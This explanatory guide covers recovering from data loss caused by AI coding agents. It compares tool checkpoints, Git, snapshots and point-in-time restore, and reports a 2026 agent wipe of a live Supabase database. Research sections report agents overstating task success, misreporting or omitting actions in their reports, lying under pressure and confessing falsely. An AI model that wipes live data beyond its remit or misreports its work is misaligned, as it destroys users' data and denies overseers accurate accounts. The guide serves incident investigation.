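Gemini CLI's checkpoints are off by default, so they help only if the user turned them on before the loss. Once they are on, according to Google's *Checkpointing*, the program takes a snapshot whenever the user approves a tool that changes files, such as `write_file` or `replace`. It commits the whole project to a separate "shadow" Git repository under `~/.gemini/history/` and doesn't change the project's own Git history. `/restore` lists the checkpoints, whose names usually include the time, the file and the tool.

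Google doesn't mention shell commands. Even if `rm` doesn't trigger a snapshot, an older one may still contain the deleted files, since each snapshot covers the whole project. Restoring it would discard any changes made after it, though. `/restore` also proposes the original tool call again, so a user in a hurry could approve the same damaging edit twice.

Claude Code's checkpoints are on by default but cover less. According to Anthropic, every user prompt creates a checkpoint, which contains only changes made by Claude Code's own file-editing tools. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, a guide for developers, lists these tools as Write, Edit and NotebookEdit. If the agent overwrites `settings.json` with Edit, the user can restore the old version, but the checkpoint doesn't capture the same change made with the shell command `sed -i`.

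Claude Code also doesn't take snapshots of symbolic or hard links, or of most edits by subagents, which are helper agents that the main one starts. It keeps the snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. The `/rewind` menu offers to restore code only if Claude Code captured file edits after the chosen point. The option may therefore be missing after a shell deletion, even if other copies of the files exist.

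Cursor automatically takes snapshots of the agent's changes, called checkpoints, stores them on the user's machine and deletes them after an unspecified time. A reply in the forum thread *Cursor 3* says Cursor makes one for every prompt in which the agent changes code. Deleting a chat also deletes its checkpoints, according to *Checkpoint storage question*, so it is safer to keep old chats after a loss. Cloud and background sessions have no restore button, according to a reply in *Restore Checkpoint not an option*.

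Users' reports suggest that Cursor's checkpoints are unreliable after shell commands. In *Lost dozens of files*, an agent had used the command line to move an app's code to another folder. Restoring a checkpoint deleted the moved files without putting them back in their original folder. In *Agent wipes files; not recoverable through Agent Checkpoints*, a user of a September 2025 version described a file change that the restore button didn't reverse and only Git could. These are only two reports, but they are reason enough to copy the project folder before restoring anything.

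Cursor's Undo and Reject buttons sometimes delete the whole file instead of reversing the agent's edit, as a reply in *Clicking undo after agent finishes work deletes the file* confirms. The reply suggests trying to restore from a checkpoint first.

Replit's checkpoints cover the most. According to Replit, the agent creates one when it completes a feature, reaches a milestone or has tested its changes, and before it tries to fix a critical problem. Each contains all the project's files, the conversation and the contents of the connected database, so restoring it undoes later file changes whether they came from an edit or a shell command. Work between two milestones has no checkpoint of its own.

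Replit's documentation is inconsistent about whether a rollback restores the development database. *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes this as optional, but according to *Data Recovery*, a rollback always restores the database along with the files and the agent's memory. The confirmation dialog lists what the rollback will affect, so the user should rely on that list.

Replit now separates the development and production databases, but publishing an app still applies any structural changes in development to production. If the agent has deleted a table in development, the user should restore it before publishing, because the deletion can otherwise spread to production.

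The vendors revise these pages without dating them, so the first row of the table gives the date each description was current. Cursor's description is the oldest and the most likely to be out of date.

| | Gemini CLI | Claude Code | Cursor | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation as of | 14 August 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 17 November 2025 | 24 June 2026 |
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
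| Time of snapshot | When the user approves a file edit | At each user prompt | At each prompt in which the agent changes code | At milestones in the agent's work |
| Location | Hidden Git repository in the home directory | `~/.claude` in the home directory | Cursor's local data | Replit's own service |
| Files that shell commands change | Only as they stood at an earlier snapshot | No | Unreliable, according to users | Yes, as they stood at the last checkpoint |
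| Files that the project's Git doesn't track | Probably; the documentation doesn't mention ignored files | Yes, if an editing tool changed them | Probably, if the agent changed them | Yes |
| Databases | None mentioned | No | None mentioned | Development only |
| Other remote services | None mentioned | No | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Other tools do cover shell commands. The sample list of checkpoints for Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, includes one from just before a `sed -i` command ran. Hermes users can also preview the differences and restore a single file.

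### Copies outside the agent tool

Git can restore committed versions, sometimes even after a hard reset or a deleted branch has left no branch pointing to them. Git doesn't remove such commits immediately. The reflog usually lists them, though by default Git drops those entries after about 30 days. `git fsck --lost-found` can find some commits that the reflog doesn't list. Running `git branch rescue <commit>` creates a branch that points to the commit, so Git won't clean it up.

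`git fsck --lost-found` may also recover the contents of a file that someone added with `git add` but never committed, though not the file's name. Git cannot recover a file that nobody added. Such files often include local databases and settings files with passwords, because programmers tell Git to ignore them.

If changes went into Git's stash, as they apparently did for Dmitry_Razumovskiy, `git stash pop` or `git stash apply` should bring them back. `apply` is safer because it leaves the stashed copy in place.

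An operating-system snapshot preserves a disk or folder as it was at one moment, whichever program changes it afterwards, so it can restore files that Git never stored or that a shell command deleted. Time Machine on a Mac, File History on Windows, and snapshots on Linux file systems such as Btrfs and ZFS all keep earlier versions, but the user must usually have set them up before the loss. The user can normally copy one file out of a snapshot without changing anything else.

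Databases need a different method because their contents change constantly. Point-in-time restore uses a full copy of the database and a log of every later change. To return to 14:09, the system loads the copy and repeats the logged changes up to that time. Replit turns this on for every production database and lets users restore to any second in the past seven days. Users have to turn on daily backups separately.

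The hosting provider may have other copies of the data that customers can't see, such as Railway's disaster backups. After Claude Code deleted a production database and its snapshots, Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day, according to Tom's Hardware.

### One deletion at 14:10

A hypothetical shop illustrates the difference between these methods. Its database holds 1,000 orders when the nightly backup runs at 02:00, and a new order arrives every ten minutes from 02:05. At 14:10 an agent runs a command that deletes the orders table and recreates it empty. The website keeps taking orders, and the owner discovers the loss at 15:00. By then the shop should have 1,078 orders, made up of the original 1,000, 73 that arrived between the backup and the deletion, and five that arrived after the deletion.

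| What the owner does | Orders afterwards | Orders missing |
|---|---|---|
| Restores the 02:00 backup over the live database | 1,000 | 78 |
| Restores the 02:00 backup separately and adds the five new orders | 1,005 | 73 |
| Returns the live database to 14:09 | 1,073 | 5 |
| Restores 14:09 to a separate database and adds the five new orders | 1,078 | 0 |
| Returns the live database to 15:00 | 5 | 1,073 |

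The last row shows an easy mistake to make, because 15:00 is the only time the owner knows without looking at a log. Adding the five new orders can also go wrong, because the new table may have started numbering from 1 again. If it did, someone has to renumber the new orders before merging.

Confusing time zones can lose the shop more orders than the deletion's aftermath did. Suppose the shop's clock is two hours ahead of UTC and the provider's log gives the deletion as 12:10 UTC. If the owner types 12:09 into a dialog that expects local time, as Replit's does, the restore goes back two hours too far and loses 12 more orders. On Replit, the owner couldn't fix this with another point-in-time restore, because a second restore can only go to an earlier moment.

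Suppose the developer committed the shop's `settings.json` at 11:00 and edited it by hand at 13:30, the operating system took a snapshot at 14:00, and the agent overwrote the file at 14:10. Restoring from Git brings back the 11:00 version, without the 13:30 edit. Restoring from the snapshot brings back the file with that edit. A Claude Code checkpoint does too if the agent overwrote the file with an editing tool, but it may contain no copy if the agent used a shell command. If the database is on a remote server, neither Git nor the snapshot contains any orders.

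### The Supabase deletion of July 2026

A developer with the Reddit name Alone_Ad_3375 had given Claude Opus 5 access to a personal website's live database at Supabase, a database hosting company. In July 2026, a command that should only have compared two versions of its structure wiped the database. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the deletion to 28 July and reproduces the start of the developer's post. In it, the developer complains that the agent "wiped my entire database" within ten minutes, and that earlier models working on the same project had never done so.

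In the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) writes that the agent was reworking the site's comparison pages. It could read the code, run commands and repair the database's structure and content on its own. For the structure, it used Prisma, a program that changes a database through a series of files called migrations.

Prisma compares migrations with another version of the database structure by running them all in a scratch database, called a shadow database. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database. Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation, as Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* on Prisma's blog.

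Antipov writes that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one. The command shows that the live address was in the wrong place, but not what the model had inferred about it. People can make the same error. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, the Railway customer azarapersi reported passing a production address to the same option and losing every table.

Claude had been sending routine progress reports when it wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed, that it was to blame, and that it had to report this immediately. This admission was more forthcoming than the Replit agent's first answer to Lemkin, and the condition of the database supported it. In Antipov's account of the admission, Claude didn't say what the developer could recover.

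The wipe affected all 22 tables, which had held user accounts, reviews, likes, 21 comparison configurations and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, disappeared because the project's outdated migrations did not include them. The other 20 were presumably recreated empty.

Backups restored only part of the lost data. Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика уже через 10 минут использования* reports that the developer restored 96 pages with the help of another model, Gemini 3.6, and that only 21 pages had no backup. The developer later rebuilt those too, and could do so in minutes because software had generated them originally. They may have been the 21 comparison configurations, since the numbers match.

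Nobody could recreate the accounts, reviews and likes this way, and neither Antipov nor Rambler reports that they were restored. The site had almost no users, so this mattered little. A shop with the same backups could have lost its customer records.

Prisma had already announced in August 2025 that it would detect common coding agents and require explicit confirmation before `prisma migrate reset`, which wipes a database (Prisma, 2025). The announcement doesn't mention `migrate diff`, which looks like a harmless comparison. Madden argues that Prisma 8 removes the danger from `migrate diff` because it plans migrations without a shadow database. He is promoting a product, but the change does close this route to data loss. He also concedes that no tool can stop an agent that has the database's password from connecting directly and deleting data.

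### The order in which to try methods

It is best to start with the newest copy and open it where a mistake can't do further damage. The first two steps below apply to any loss, the third and fourth to databases, and the fifth and sixth to files.

1. Cancel the deletion if the provider allows it, as Railway now does for volumes. This returns everything up to the last moment.

2. Save what is there now. For a database, this means exporting the remaining rows and a list of tables with their row counts. For files, it means copying the project folder, including `.git`, and the folder that contains the agent's checkpoints.

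3. Use point-in-time restore to return to just before the deletion, in a separate database if the service offers this. If it only restores over the live data, as Replit does, the user should begin with the latest moment that could have preceded the deletion. If the rows are missing, an earlier attempt is still possible.

4. Try the newest ordinary backup, again in a separate place, and ask the provider about copies that its website doesn't show. A gap in the list of backups is not always a fault. Replit, for instance, skips daily backups while a database is inactive.

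5. Copy individual files out of Git or an operating-system snapshot. If the newest version is missing, restore the agent's checkpoint. It may contain more recent work, but restoring it can change many files at once.

6. Run file-recovery software from another disk, and save whatever it finds there too.

7. Rebuild the rest from other sources, such as payment records, emails or the code that generated the data. A user who lost a Supabase database to Google's Antigravity described having to do this by hand in *Critical Bug Report*. It was manageable only because the app had few active clients.

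A person should type the restore commands or at least read each one before it runs, because the agent may have misunderstood the system it damaged.

### When a restore destroys evidence

Restoring over a damaged database erases the damage, which may be the best evidence of its cause. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* reports that a wipe at Wisp emptied every group of tables that Prisma managed but left those belonging to an agent framework untouched. The investigation concluded that only a Prisma command could have left this pattern. A script that named the same tables would have left it too, so the conclusion is too strong, but the pattern did narrow the search, and restoring over the live data would have erased it.

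In the Supabase case, the missing `BlogPost` and `ApiKey` tables are a similar clue because they match the gaps in the old migrations, but they aren't conclusive either. The same Prisma command left azarapersi with no tables, perhaps because the migrations failed to run. An investigator therefore needs the migration files as well as the list of tables.

Like Replit's rollback, Gemini CLI's `/restore` also returns the chat to an earlier point, so the user should copy the chat before running it. Claude Code lets the user restore the code and keep the conversation, which is the better choice after a loss.

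The agent's version of a file is evidence even if it is wrong, and restoring an earlier version can destroy it. In *'Restore Checkpoint' permanently destroys change history*, a Cursor user complained that they couldn't recover the discarded changes, despite the program's assurance that they could undo a restore later. Replit lets users roll forward after a rollback, but only until they make new changes.

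When a user restores a production database from a daily backup, Replit keeps the replaced data, and its support staff can bring it back. But after a point-in-time restore, the user can't return to the damaged state, so the export in the second step may be the only copy of it.

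## Asking the agent what it did and why

Once someone has saved the records, the agent is worth questioning, because it can search a long session in seconds. How far to trust an answer depends largely on what text the model had when writing it.

### What the model has to work from

The model has no memory of running a command apart from its context window, which is the text the harness sends it for each reply. When a user asks "What did you delete?", the model can answer from that text, from general knowledge learned in training, and from the output of any new commands it has the harness run. In a short session this may be enough, because the context window still contains the deletion command and its output.

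The saved transcript can contain more than the model's context window. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that clears older tool results, such as file contents, once a conversation passes a set size. Anthropic's servers clear these results before the text reaches the model, while the user's program keeps the full history. An investigator who finds a command's output in the transcript could therefore wrongly assume that the model still had it when explaining the loss.

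Summaries of long conversations leave similar gaps. According to Anthropic's *Context window*, Claude Code rereads up to five files after it summarizes a session. It would read their current contents, so if the agent had damaged one of them, the model would receive the damaged version. The same page says that a subagent works in its own context window and returns only a summary and a little metadata. If a subagent ran the deletion, the main agent's account is second-hand, and the investigator needs the subagent's log.

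Reasoning that the model wrote before a command may also be missing. As of June 2026, Anthropic's *Context windows* stated that its service removes earlier reasoning from later turns, but its *Extended thinking* lists Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models among the models that keep it by default. The PocketOS agent ran on Opus 4.6, so its reasoning from before the deletion may have been in the context window when Crane asked for an explanation, if Cursor sent it back with the rest of the conversation. The published reply doesn't show whether it was there.

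### How an answer goes wrong

Suppose a clean-up script printed the paths of 400 deleted files, and the service later cleared that output from the model's context but kept the command that started the script. If the user asks for a list of the deleted files, the model can write one based on the script's code or an earlier folder listing, and it will look just like a list copied from the output.

Sometimes the output is there but misleading. The command `pg_dump shop 2>/dev/null | gzip > backup.sql.gz` is meant to save a compressed copy of a database called `shop`. `2>/dev/null` discards error messages, and in Bash the exit code normally comes from the last program, `gzip`. If `pg_dump` can't connect, the command still prints nothing, returns zero and leaves a tiny file with the right name. The agent may then honestly report that it made a backup before deleting anything, though the file's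 size would reveal the problem. Agents also make the opposite mistake, as when Gemini CLI's agent decided that a folder command had "likely failed silently".

An agent's account can also be wrong because the agent lacks facts about the platform, which probably explains why the Replit agent claimed that rollback didn't cover databases. Rereading the session can't correct this kind of mistake.

The user's question can also introduce an error. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes ChatGPT apologising for advice it had never given, after the user claimed it had recommended hiring a giraffe as a startup's chief executive.

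Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with the user. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) tested 17 models, partly with questions built on false assumptions. When a model hadn't corrected the assumption, the researchers later asked it directly whether the assumption was true. Models recognised between 51% and 75% of these assumptions as false, so in most cases they could have corrected the assumption when first asked the question but didn't.

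Emotion can make this worse, at least in some models. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained to sound warmer. Both made more errors when the user added a wrong belief to a question, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The warm versions made 6.8 percentage points more errors than the originals on plain questions, and 12.1 points more when the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief. The study did not involve lost data, but an upset user with a wrong theory about a deletion is in much the same position.

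Training a model for honesty doesn't prevent false confessions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions, with the report rewarded only for honesty. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in only 4.4% of cases on average. However, *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, reports that in tests of hallucination, the invention of false information, the model admitted a real hallucination in 39.2% of cases and one that had not happened in 11%, so more than a fifth of its admissions in those tests were false.

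A model may also correct the user in a way that is easy to miss. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models often mix a correction with agreement, hedges and roundabout phrasing, in all five languages tested. After a data loss, a reply could open with an apology and mention three paragraphs later that the log contains no delete command. A user who copies the apology into an incident report without reading to the end would miss the correction.

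Finally, the user may be asking in the wrong session. A new session starts without the old conversation, so a model asked there why it deleted a database has no trace of the event unless it finds one on disk. It may accept the question's assumptions and invent a reason. It may also search the project's files, Git history and saved transcripts, which can be useful, but a statement like "I ran the command at 14:10" is then inferred from those files. Users can easily overlook the missing context after restarting an editor or rolling back a chat.

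### Research on models' explanations of themselves

Researchers have also studied whether models can report on the computation behind their answers, and one of the clearest failures involves simple addition.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2025), by Anthropic researchers, traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable, and followed their influence on the answer. One pathway estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ended in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The researchers also traced the calculation in that conversation and found the same features,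 with no carrying.

A model's explanation of how it adds may differ from how it actually adds because it learns the two differently. It learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but training shapes its ability to add through a different process that nobody writes down. The same could apply when an agent explains a deletion, since models have plenty of human apologies and incident reports to imitate. The addition example covers only one small model and one kind of task, so it can't show how often explanations are wrong.

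Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can also be incomplete. In 2025 Anthropic gave models questions with hints and checked whether their written reasoning mentioned a hint they had used. One prompt told the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Claude's reasoning acknowledged this 41% of the time, and the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 did so 19% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Even reasoning written just before a deletion may therefore omit what most influenced the command.

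Other experiments have found that models have some ability to report their internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a Claude model's internal activity while it processed text in capital letters, then subtracted its activity for a comparison text. Lindsey added the resulting pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 said it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the answer. Under the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified injected concepts about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that models may invent the details they add.

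Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to an incident inquiry, because it asked a model about something in its own previous answer. Lindsey inserted the unrelated word "bread" into the record of that answer, and Opus 4.1 said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before that word, the model said it had meant to write it. Its answer therefore depended partly on earlier internal activity, as well as on the visible text. This means a claim such as "I didn't intend that" may sometimes have a basis, but the experiment also led the model to claim an intention that Lindsey had planted.

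Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that a model must inspect its own states to detect an injected thought. They thought the model might only be reacting to something unusual, so they added trials in which they told it in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept but left its internal activity unaltered. Two models that could distinguish injections from normal trials, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, often classified these trials as injections too. When they offered "altered text" as a separate answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. They had no access to the Claude model that Lindsey tested, and they conclude only that such tests can't establish introspection, not that models lack it.

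Success also depends heavily on the setup. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed a model's activity at one of nine numbered sentences and asked it which sentence it was. OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time when the disturbance came at the earliest layer but only 37.7% at a slightly later one, compared with 11.1% for random guessing. For disturbances at the earliest layer, a simple statistical classifier that read the model's internal activity was right 99.1% of the time. The location was thus easy to extract, so a model could report it without broad access to its own workings.

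Some research supports the more positive view. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identified internal components that influence whether a model reports a disturbance and which position it names. This is evidence that such reports depend on the disturbance itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It cites one study in which a model trained to predict its own behaviour apparently used information that its behaviour alone did not reveal, and another in which a model's judgements about grammar matched its internal probabilities no better than other models' judgements did.

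These experiments test much simpler reports than an explanation of why an agent deleted a database. In most of them, the researchers also knew the right answer because they had made the internal change themselves. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a benchmark built on this principle, points out that without a known answer, a true report and one that merely sounds true receive the same score. After a real incident there is no known answer to check against, so the confidence and detail of a model's stated reason don't help show that it is true.

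### Confabulation, deception and error

People describe an agent's false account in three main ways. The simplest is error, which means that the model's answer followed from missing or wrong information.

Confabulation is a term from the study of brain injuries. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes patients who give plausible but false explanations of their own behaviour and sincerely believe them. Healthy people do something similar. In experiments that the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently explained their choices with reasons that had not determined them. Applied to a language model, the word means a sincere-sounding invention that fills a gap. This use is an analogy, since nobody has shown that a model believes its explanation as a patient does.

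Deception requires the model to believe that its statement is false, and researchers on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog define lying the same way. To test for this, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, which show what it would say without a reason to mislead. It found that leading models often lied under pressure, and that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Deception is therefore a realistic possibility that shouldn't be ruled out just because the agent is a language model.

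| Description | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Error | The relevant output or documentation was missing from the context window, and the answer becomes correct once the model receives it |
| Confabulation | The account contains details that have no source in the context window and change when someone repeats the question |
| Deception | The model answers correctly when asked neutrally but repeatedly gives the same false answer when the truth would count against it |

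A single incident seldom shows whether the wording of the question changed the agent's answer. The user has one reply, and the same model could have written a different one on a second attempt. A test would send the exact conversation to the same version of the model many times, with a neutral question in some runs and an accusing one in others. Replit could have run this test on the agent's first message to Lemkin, which left out the deletion command, but an outsider with screenshots could not. By the time anyone runs the test, the harness may have shortened the conversation, and the vendor may have replaced the model.

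The results could still be ambiguous. A model might confess to something it didn't do because an angry user assumed it had, but answer correctly when asked neutrally. This would look like a lie under the test for deception, even though the false confession is against the agent's apparent interest. Explanations can also change without becoming clearly false. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) reports that agents under pressure to finish a task shift from explanations based on their rules to justifications of what they have already done, sometimes even when they have broken no rule.

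In OpenAI's confession experiments, almost all of the missed violations came from unclear instructions or mistakes the model had not recognised, which suggests that error is common. That model had special training, so the finding doesn't justify assuming that an ordinary coding agent made an honest mistake. An incident report can avoid the problem by describing the claim as false or unsupported and listing what was in the model's context window. It should use "lied" or "confabulated" only if somebody has run the comparison.

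### What to ask for

Questions to the agent are most useful when a person can check the answers. An agent can search a long transcript for every command that touched a given folder, list the files that its editing tools changed, or explain an unfamiliar option in a command. It can also suggest explanations to check against the log, such as "I guessed" in the PocketOS case. Whether data can be recovered is a question for the provider.

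The following procedure combines research findings with steps that are only reasonable precautions. None of the studies above tested the whole procedure on a real data loss.

1. Work from a copy of the transcript, in a session that has no access to the damaged system. This is a precaution against unrequested repairs.

2. Ask neutrally, without naming a culprit, a cause or an emotion. The sycophancy studies support this step, though they used factual questions and false assumptions instead of deletions.

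3. Ask for the logged line behind each statement, with its time, exact command and output, and allow "not in the log" as an answer. OpenAI's researchers trained their model to give evidence and list uncertainties in its confessions, but they did not test whether the request alone improves an untrained model's answers. The main benefit is that a person can check the lines.

4. Encourage candour. A sentence such as "An incomplete answer is better than a guess" costs nothing. The researchers on Anthropic's blog found that prompts encouraging honesty were among the better techniques in their tests, which used models that made false statements.

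5. Repeat the question in a fresh session, supplied with the full transcript and preferably using a different model. Describe the file as "a log of a coding session" so that the model has no reason to apologise for it. This is a reasonable step, since it restores output that the original session may have lost. If the transcript is too long, split it at logged commands and keep each result with its call.

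6. Look up every cited line in the original transcript. Two sessions that agree have still read the same text and may have made the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker than one matching record.

An invented case shows how much the wording can matter. A shop's orders table is empty, and the transcript contains three relevant entries:

| Line | Command | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 212 | `psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "SELECT count(*) FROM orders"` | 1073 |
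| 218 | `npm run db:reset` | Error: connection refused |
| 231 | `psql "$DATABASE_URL" -c "SELECT count(*) FROM orders"` | 0 |

The owner could ask, "Why did you panic and wipe the orders table when I told you not to touch it?" This question assumes that the model wiped the table, that it did so out of panic, and that it disobeyed an instruction. The `db:reset` command at line 218 fits that account, so the model could easily reply that it ran a reset without permission and is deeply sorry. Everyone would then blame `db:reset`, although the log shows that the command failed to connect.

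A neutral version would be, "List every command in this log that read, changed or could have removed rows in the orders table. Give the line number, the exact command and its output. If the log does not show what removed the rows, say so." A good answer would list the three lines and state that no logged command is known to have removed anything. The owner would then have two better leads. Another program may have emptied the table between lines 212 and 231, or `DATABASE_URL` may have changed between those lines. If the URL changed, the second count came from a different database, and the 1,073 orders may still be in the first one.

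## How often agents' reports match their records

Several studies from 2026 compare agents' reports with logs, mostly from ordinary programming sessions in which nobody lost anything. Their figures are easy to misread because some researchers counted false statements and others counted omissions.

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear a project's build folder, and the agent runs `rm -rf build uploads`, which also deletes customers' pictures. Its report could mislead the user in several ways:

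| Report | Problem |
|---|---|
| "I cleared the build folder." | True, but leaves out the loss of `uploads` |
| "I cleared the build folder and one other." | True, but without the detail that would reveal the loss |
| "I cleared the build folder and touched nothing else." | False |

Checking each sentence against the log would reveal a problem only in the last report. Finding the problem in the first requires searching the log for commands that the report omits.

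### False and unsupported claims

The best estimate of how often reports contain false claims comes from Yang and colleagues, who found them in 162 of 435 reports (37.24%). They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions logged with the capture tool Entire, and took one complete report from each session that had one. They excluded reports that were out of scope or that they could not classify. One author compared the claims in each remaining report with the conversation and tool records that came before it, and another verified the judgements. They did not count a claim as unfaithful just because there was no test.

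The 37.24% is the share of reports with at least one unfaithful claim. The share of individual claims that were unfaithful is lower. In 409 of the reports, the researchers identified 2,356 claims that the records could confirm or refute, or nearly six per report. They don't say how many of these claims were unfaithful, but the accuracy scores they published for their automatic detector imply that about a fifth were.

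Of the 162 reports, 62 contained one unfaithful claim, 43 contained two, and 57 contained three or more. Those 57 reports therefore contain more than half of all the unfaithful claims, so anyone who finds one unfaithful claim in a report has good reason to check the rest of it.

To study what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues used different material. They collected 395 claims that a user had challenged and that the agent had then admitted were wrong or had corrected. They could classify 339 of these, and some fell into more than one category:

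| Category | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The user wanted a dropdown menu. The agent updated one form and reported "All changes are in place", but other controls on the same page still used text boxes |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent added four to-do files to the existing six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent player, though no test had isolated that component |
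| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was already in a set of changes, but the project had merged that set more than an hour before the fix existed |

Most of these reports describe some work the agent really did, such as updating a form and creating four files, so a quick look at the project can seem to confirm them.

The other 56 claims remained unresolved because the records did not show the state of the work at the relevant moment. In all 56 cases the agent had already conceded the point to the user, but the researchers could not tell from its admission what had been wrong with the claim, or whether anything had. They note that missing code, images or runtime information may make a case impossible to settle. After a deletion, the agent may itself have deleted the missing material.

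The category figures count only problems that a user noticed and the agent conceded, which is their main weakness. A feature that still fails is easy to notice, which may partly explain why overstated success is so common. The figure of 37.24% doesn't depend on users noticing anything, but it covers only public projects whose developers chose to share their logs. Yang and colleagues describe it as a result for the sampled reports, not an estimate for the whole collection.

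Tang and colleagues used developers' objections to study the question. Their language model extracted 29,896 candidate episodes from the 20,574 sessions, and a second pass discarded those that the quoted evidence didn't support, which left 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes. In one, a developer asked the agent to check item by item that a piece of work was complete. The agent replied that all ten tasks were done and the feature worked end to end. The developer tried it and immediately got an error, because the database had no column for the data the feature needed to store.

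The 22.58% is a share of objections, so it can't be compared directly with the 37.24%. The study didn't count false reports that developers believed. This is its main weakness, and it matters most for reports about things users rarely check, such as backups.

Tang and colleagues also found that self-reporting problems made up a growing share of episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. This does not mean that agents' reports became less accurate, because the overall number of episodes per user message fell over the same period. The mix of tools also changed. Self-reporting problems made up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions (26.66%), which came mostly from the later months, than in code editors (20.36%). The share rose within each group, but neither increase was statistically significant.

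### Measuring what reports leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's work appears in its report. They analysed 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, with 355,942 tool calls. For each session, they compared the agent's stated plan, its tool-call log and its report, which they took to be the last message. They reduced all three to sequences of broad action types, such as read, write and execute.

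Their measure of omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report matches:

omission = 1 − (matched actions ÷ all logged actions)

Divergence measures how far the agent departed from its plan. It uses the longest common subsequence, or LCS, which is the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, even if other steps come between them:

divergence = 1 − (LCS of plan and log ÷ number of planned steps)

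The repair index shows whether the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log:

repair = (LCS of report and plan ÷ number of steps in report) − (LCS of report and log ÷ number of steps in report)

The measure runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan, and a negative value means it is closer to the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads the file, edits it twice, reads it again and stops. It then reports, "I updated the file and ran the tests."

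| Text or record | Sequence |
|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, write, write, read |
| Report | write, execute |

The claim about updating the file matches one of the four logged actions, and the claim about the tests matches none. Omission is therefore 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

The plan and the log share the series "read, write", which is two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

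The plan contains both steps of the report in the right order, which gives 2/2 = 1. The log contains only the write, which gives 1/2. The repair index is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the report is closer to the plan than to the log. The report includes a test run that the agent planned but never carried out.

If the agent had written only "I updated the file", the report would have been true and the repair index would have been 0, but the omission score would still have been 0.75. An honest short report and a false one get the same omission score if they match the same number of actions.

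Across 5,115 sessions, average omission was 0.906, so reports mentioned about 9.4% of the actions on average. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also gave a model each report by itself and asked it to list the types of action the report implied. They scored each list with F1, which combines the share of listed actions that were right with the share of logged actions that the list included. In the example, a reader of the report would list a write and an execute. One of those two is right, and it matches one of the four logged actions, so F1 is (2 × 0.5 × 0.25) ÷ (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.33. Real reports averaged 0.202.

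These results partly reflect how omission was calculated. The researchers matched each claim to at most one action, so a claim such as "I updated all twelve files" accounts for only one of twelve edits. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Even if each claim matched a different action, omission would be at least 1 − 4/59, or about 0.93. The researchers also compared only the last message with the log of the whole session, although an agent may have reported its earlier work in earlier messages. A short, accurate report would therefore usually produce a figure near 0.9.

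The omission score also counts every action equally, so a report that leaves out fifty file reads can have a higher score than one that leaves out one disastrous deletion, even though the first report may include everything the user needs. The action types make this harder to see, since a command that deletes a folder and a command that runs the tests would normally both count as "execute".

In the repair results, the median index was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. In sessions with high divergence, the reports tended to resemble what the agent had intended to do. If an investigator finds the same steps in an agent's plan and its report, the match therefore does not confirm that the agent carried them out.

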